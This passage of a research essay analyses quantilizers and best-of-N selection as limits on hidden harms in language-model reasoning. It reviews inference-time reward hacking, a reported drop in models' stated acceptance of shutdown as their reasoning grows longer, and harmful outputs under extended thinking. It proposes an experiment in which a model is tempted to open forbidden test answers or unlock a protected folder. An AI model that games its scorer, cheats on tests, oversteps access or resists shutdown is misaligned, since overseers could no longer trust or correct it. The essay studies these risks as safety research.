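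*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) gives a formal reason to treat reasoning as a series of choices. In its model, thinking steps change the agent's internal state, and the agent learns to take them when they lead it to choose better outward actions.

Best-of-N selection differs from quantilizing in two ways. Most systems keep the top-scoring sample instead of drawing at random from a top fraction. More importantly, nobody has shown that γ, the trained model's distribution over lines of reasoning, is safe. Developers often train these models by rewarding responses that score well, so training has already selected for an imperfect score before best-of-N selects again. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes a result by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback made models more persuasive,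 and people accepted their wrong answers more often.

Most of the experiments also measure wrong answers to mathematics problems, not hidden harms. They can show whether selection finds misjudged reasoning, but they are weak evidence about rare catastrophes because a wrong answer is a small loss.

### Selecting from more samples

Huang and colleagues sampled 20,000 responses to each problem and scored them with four reward models of different sizes. The table gives the change in accuracy relative to unselected responses for the small model Phi-3-Mini on a set of school mathematics problems. The pessimistic rule is the cut-off rule they recommend over best-of-N.

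| Reward model | Best of 8,192 | Pessimistic rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| GEMMA-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| LLAMA-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ARMO-RM (7 billion) | +13.1% | +12.4% |

With the weakest reward model, accuracy rose at first and then fell as N grew, until selection did worse than no selection. With the two strongest, choosing the best of 8,192 responses did about as well as the pessimistic rule, even though the researchers had picked the best setting for that rule. Choosing the best of 8,192 can make a response up to 8,192 times as likely, which allows almost any increase in hidden harm, yet only one of the four reward models led to damage here. The bound describes the worst case, and the typical damage depends on the reward model.

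Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, used a large reward model as a stand-in for true quality and trained much smaller ones to imitate its preferences, in some runs with a quarter of the labels wrong. They then used the small models to select among 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, as the number of responses compared increased, quality as measured by the large model rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. Where a small model's scores conflicted with the large model's throughout, the best policy was not to select at all.

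Khalaf and colleagues recommend *soft best-of-N*, which picks from the N samples at random but gives higher-scoring ones more weight. With the right weighting, quality stayed at its peak. But their method for finding that weighting needs some measurements of true quality, which a designer worried about hidden harms may not have. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that soft selection helped only modestly in robot control, because no single weighting was best on both of the paper's measures under every kind of scoring error.

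None of these experiments used a quantilizer, but a variant of one of Khalaf and colleagues' set-ups is simple enough to calculate. Suppose true quality rises steadily from 0 to 0.95 over the bottom 95% of the ranking, and then falls steadily from 0.95 to 0 over the top 5%. The average quality of the selected response, a result new here, is:

| Limit on each response | Best-of-N | Quantilizer |
| --- | --- | --- |
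| 1 (no selection) | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

The quantilizer does better under mild selection and worse under strong selection. At q = 0.05, it picks only from the misjudged top 5%, whereas best-of-20 still picks from below that about a third of the time. So randomizing over the top fraction doesn't help if the whole fraction is misjudged. The designer has to choose q well above the misjudged share, which again requires knowing something about the score's errors.

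That share can dominate at large N even if it is small. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) compares the highest-scoring right answers with the highest-scoring wrong ones, and shows that best-of-N can favor wrong answers if their scores vary more. For example, suppose half of all answers are right and scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for right answers, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for wrong ones. Right answers then make up about 76% of the answers that score above 1, but only about 2% of those that score above 3.

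A verifier that only passes or fails answers has a similar weakness. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) had human experts recheck answers that a verifier had passed. False passes were more common on problems where the model had needed more attempts before one passed. Base rates explain why. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. If the model solves a problem half the time, about 1% of the passes are false. If it solves the problem one time in 1,000, about 91% are false. The same base-rate problem limits a quantilizer when good computations are very rare under γ, because hard selection then selects mostly errors.

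The gains from extra samples also shrink quickly, even when the score measures quality perfectly. If true quality follows a bell curve, the best of N samples averages at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean, a standard result that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies to best-of-N. Going from 100 samples to 10,000 raises the best sample's average quality from about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean to 3.9, while the limit on hidden harm rises a hundredfold.

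### Guiding the search at every step

A *process reward model* scores unfinished reasoning, so a system can drop weak lines of reasoning early and extend strong ones. The limits multiply over steps, so the theory allows far more damage from selecting at each step than from choosing among whole answers. Experimental results are mixed.

*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) analyzes a search that keeps only the highest-scoring line of reasoning at each step. The search fails once a line that can no longer reach the right answer outscores every line that still can. If each step had a 2% chance of this happening, a 30-step search would fail about 45% of the time. Keeping several lines helps because the search then fails only if several scoring errors happen together.

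According to Joo and Klabjan, step-guided search with ready-made scorers often does worse than best-of-N. They cite a 2025 experiment by Cinquin and colleagues in which the gap widened as the search went deeper. Joo and Klabjan propose keeping lines of reasoning that score well but also differ from one another. This improved step-guided search by 17% to 35% on average and beat the comparison methods, including selection among whole answers, in 14 of 16 settings.

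*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that guiding the search by taking the best of eight candidates at every step did slightly better than taking the best of eight whole answers, with a 72-billion-parameter scorer in each case. The paper cautions that the highest-scoring step may still be wrong. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) examines when a wider search lowers quality and attributes the loss to overestimated scores.

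These comparisons hold the number of samples roughly equal, but not the total amount of selection. Taking the best of eight whole answers makes any answer at most eight times as likely, while taking the best of eight at each of ten steps can make a line of reasoning 8¹⁰, or about a billion, times as likely. The two methods sometimes perform about equally well, which suggests that the worst case is far from typical in mathematics, but this doesn't show what would happen to a harm that the scorer can't detect.

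### Longer reasoning

An agent that thinks for longer isn't necessarily selecting more strongly. If lines of reasoning aren't chosen by score, a longer time limit only changes γ, so experiments on reasoning length are evidence about the catastrophe rate c, not the factor 1/q.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tests models on tasks designed so that longer reasoning might worsen performance. In one task, models had to say how many fruits someone with an apple and an orange has, with irrelevant mathematics added to the question. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Showing the model some solved examples largely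 corrected this.

Part of the experiment comes close to selection. Gema and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length. With five distractors in the fruit question, DeepSeek R1's accuracy was 70% for the shortest answers and 30% for the longest. A scorer that used length as a measure of care would therefore have picked much worse answers than a random draw.

Gema and colleagues also gave models multiple-choice questions about being shut down. As reasoning grew longer, the share of answers in which Claude Sonnet 4 accepted shutdown fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose from 72% to 76% for OpenAI's o3 and hardly changed for DeepSeek R1. The researchers singled out this task because it showed a clear trend, while most of the other safety tasks showed flat or noisy results. The answers are also stated preferences, which may not predict what a model would do.

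Two studies found larger effects. In *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026), the "alignment loss rate" of the model Qwen3-8B on altered logic questions rose from 7.3% without reasoning to 16.6% with a reasoning length of 4,096. For the larger Qwen3-14B, it rose from 3.1% to 5.4%. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) examined a 3-billion-parameter model trained on examples of reasoning. The model used extended thinking in 46% of its responses, and 41.7% of those were harmful, compared with 1.9% of the rest. This gap doesn't prove that extended thinking caused the harm, because the model may have used it mainly for the more dangerous requests. Across the models tested, two-thirds of the harmful responses with extended thinking mentioned safety or ethics in the reasoning.

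Those figures still show why trained reasoning can be a poor base distribution. Overall, about 20% of that model's responses were harmful, so the cost bound guarantees nothing once q is 0.2 or less. If a score merely favored extended thinking, a quantilizer with q = 0.46 would raise the share of harmful responses to 41.7%.

Other work suggests the opposite or leaves the question open. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) tests the hypothesis that longer reasoning brings a model's answers closer to what its values recommend, with diminishing returns. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) describes it as unclear whether longer thinking helps models deliberate about harmful requests. Because the effect of longer reasoning varies so much between models and tasks, a designer would have to measure c separately for each length of reasoning the agent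 might use.

### Learning which reasoning is worth running

A quantilizer over computations needs a score for them, and language models can learn one. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* trained models with a reward for each line of reasoning z about a question x with correct answer y. As *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) sets it out, the reward is

log p(y | x, z) − log p(y | x) − λ × (number of tokens in z),

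where λ is the price of a token. Suppose λ is 0.001. Reasoning that raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8 is worth up to 1,386 tokens, but reasoning that raises it from 0.90 to 0.95 is worth only 54. The trained models learned to reason briefly about easy problems and at length about hard ones.

Later systems make these decisions while the model works. *MetaCtrl* (2026) adds a separate controller that decides whether to continue a line of reasoning, redirect it or stop. Dahal and colleagues tested their meta-reasoning agent against simpler control on four benchmarks with three frontier models. The agent did better in every matched comparison at the main budgets, and often kept improving after the simpler control had leveled off.

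Models do this less well without such help. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) cites a finding by Fan and colleagues that reasoning models dividing one token budget among several questions respond only weakly to how many points each is worth.

A useful score for computations seems achievable, but these studies measured usefulness by task performance. The reward in the formula counts only the correct answer and the tokens, so training would teach the model to skip any safety check that doesn't make the correct answer more likely. Better metareasoning of this kind could make hidden harms worse, because the score would more accurately rank computations that help with the task but are unsafe.

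### Earlier experiments with quantilizers

The experiments that did use quantilizers applied them to behavior. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Tom Everitt and colleagues placed an agent on a small grid with one, two or four goal tiles, each giving a reward of 0.9 per step. A faulty tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0, and empty tiles gave 0.1. The quantilizing agent explored the grid, picked a random tile among those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stayed there. The researchers compared it with Q-learning, a standard method that maximizes observed reward, over 100 runs of a million steps each.

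| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The figures are average true rewards. A random choice among the goal tiles and the faulty one should earn 0.45 with one goal, 0.60 with two and 0.72 with four, whichever δ the agent uses. The results for two and four goals are close to these values. With one goal and δ = 0.8 the agent earned only 0.05, so it can't have been choosing evenly between the two tiles. The experiment illustrates the theory when faulty options are scarce, and shows how an implementation can depart from it.

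Carey used 901 recordings of people playing the car task, 3,835 of the hopping robot and 380 of pinball, and trained networks to imitate the top-scoring fraction q of each set. This only approximates a quantilizer, because the networks see a limited sample and copy it imperfectly. At q = 0.01, the top fraction contains about nine recordings for the car, 38 for the robot and four for pinball. The small samples for the car and pinball may partly explain why a quantilizer clearly beat imitation only with the robot. An experiment on reasoning would largely avoid this problem, because a language model can generate thousands of samples with little compute.

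### A direct test

A direct test would compare quantilizing over whole lines of reasoning with quantilizing over single steps, using the same total selection, and measure a harm that the score can't detect. For example, a model could write programs in exactly eight steps on an isolated machine, and each program's score would be the share of tests it passes. A second model would predict that share for unfinished programs.

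The experimenters could plant two temptations. One is a file of test answers that the instructions forbid the model to open. Opening it takes one step. The other is a protected folder, which takes three steps to use: finding a password, unlocking the folder and copying its contents. A log hidden from the scorer would record whether the model did either.

Suppose each harm occurs in 0.5% of ordinary samples. Eight steps with q = 0.707 allow the same total selection as a single choice with q = 1/16, because 0.707⁸ is 1/16. If each harm depends only on the steps that commit it, the theory gives these limits, which are new here:

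| Method | One-step harm | Three-step harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary sampling | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Whole lines, q = 1/16 | 8% | 8% |
| Single steps, q = 0.707 | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Single steps, q = 1/16 | 8% | None |

With equal total selection, choosing step by step could therefore be safer than choosing among whole lines of reasoning for harms that take only a few steps. Choosing among whole lines would give the higher average score, by Taylor's converse, so the experimenters should also measure true quality with tests that the scorer doesn't use. A sample of 10,000 ordinary lines would contain about 50 cases of each harm, enough to place its rate between roughly 0.36% and 0.64%.

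The log should also cover discarded lines of reasoning. If the system picks from the ten best of 160 complete lines, it opens the forbidden file an average of 0.8 times per decision, even when the line it picks does not open it.

The most informative result would be the rate of one-step harm with q = 0.707. Unless the implementation is faulty, this rate can't exceed 8%, however the steps depend on one another. But it could be well above 0.7% if earlier choices lead the model toward the forbidden file. Taylor suspected that quantilizing each choice independently is usually safe, and the excess over 0.7% would measure how far this is from true for an agent that remembers its own reasoning.
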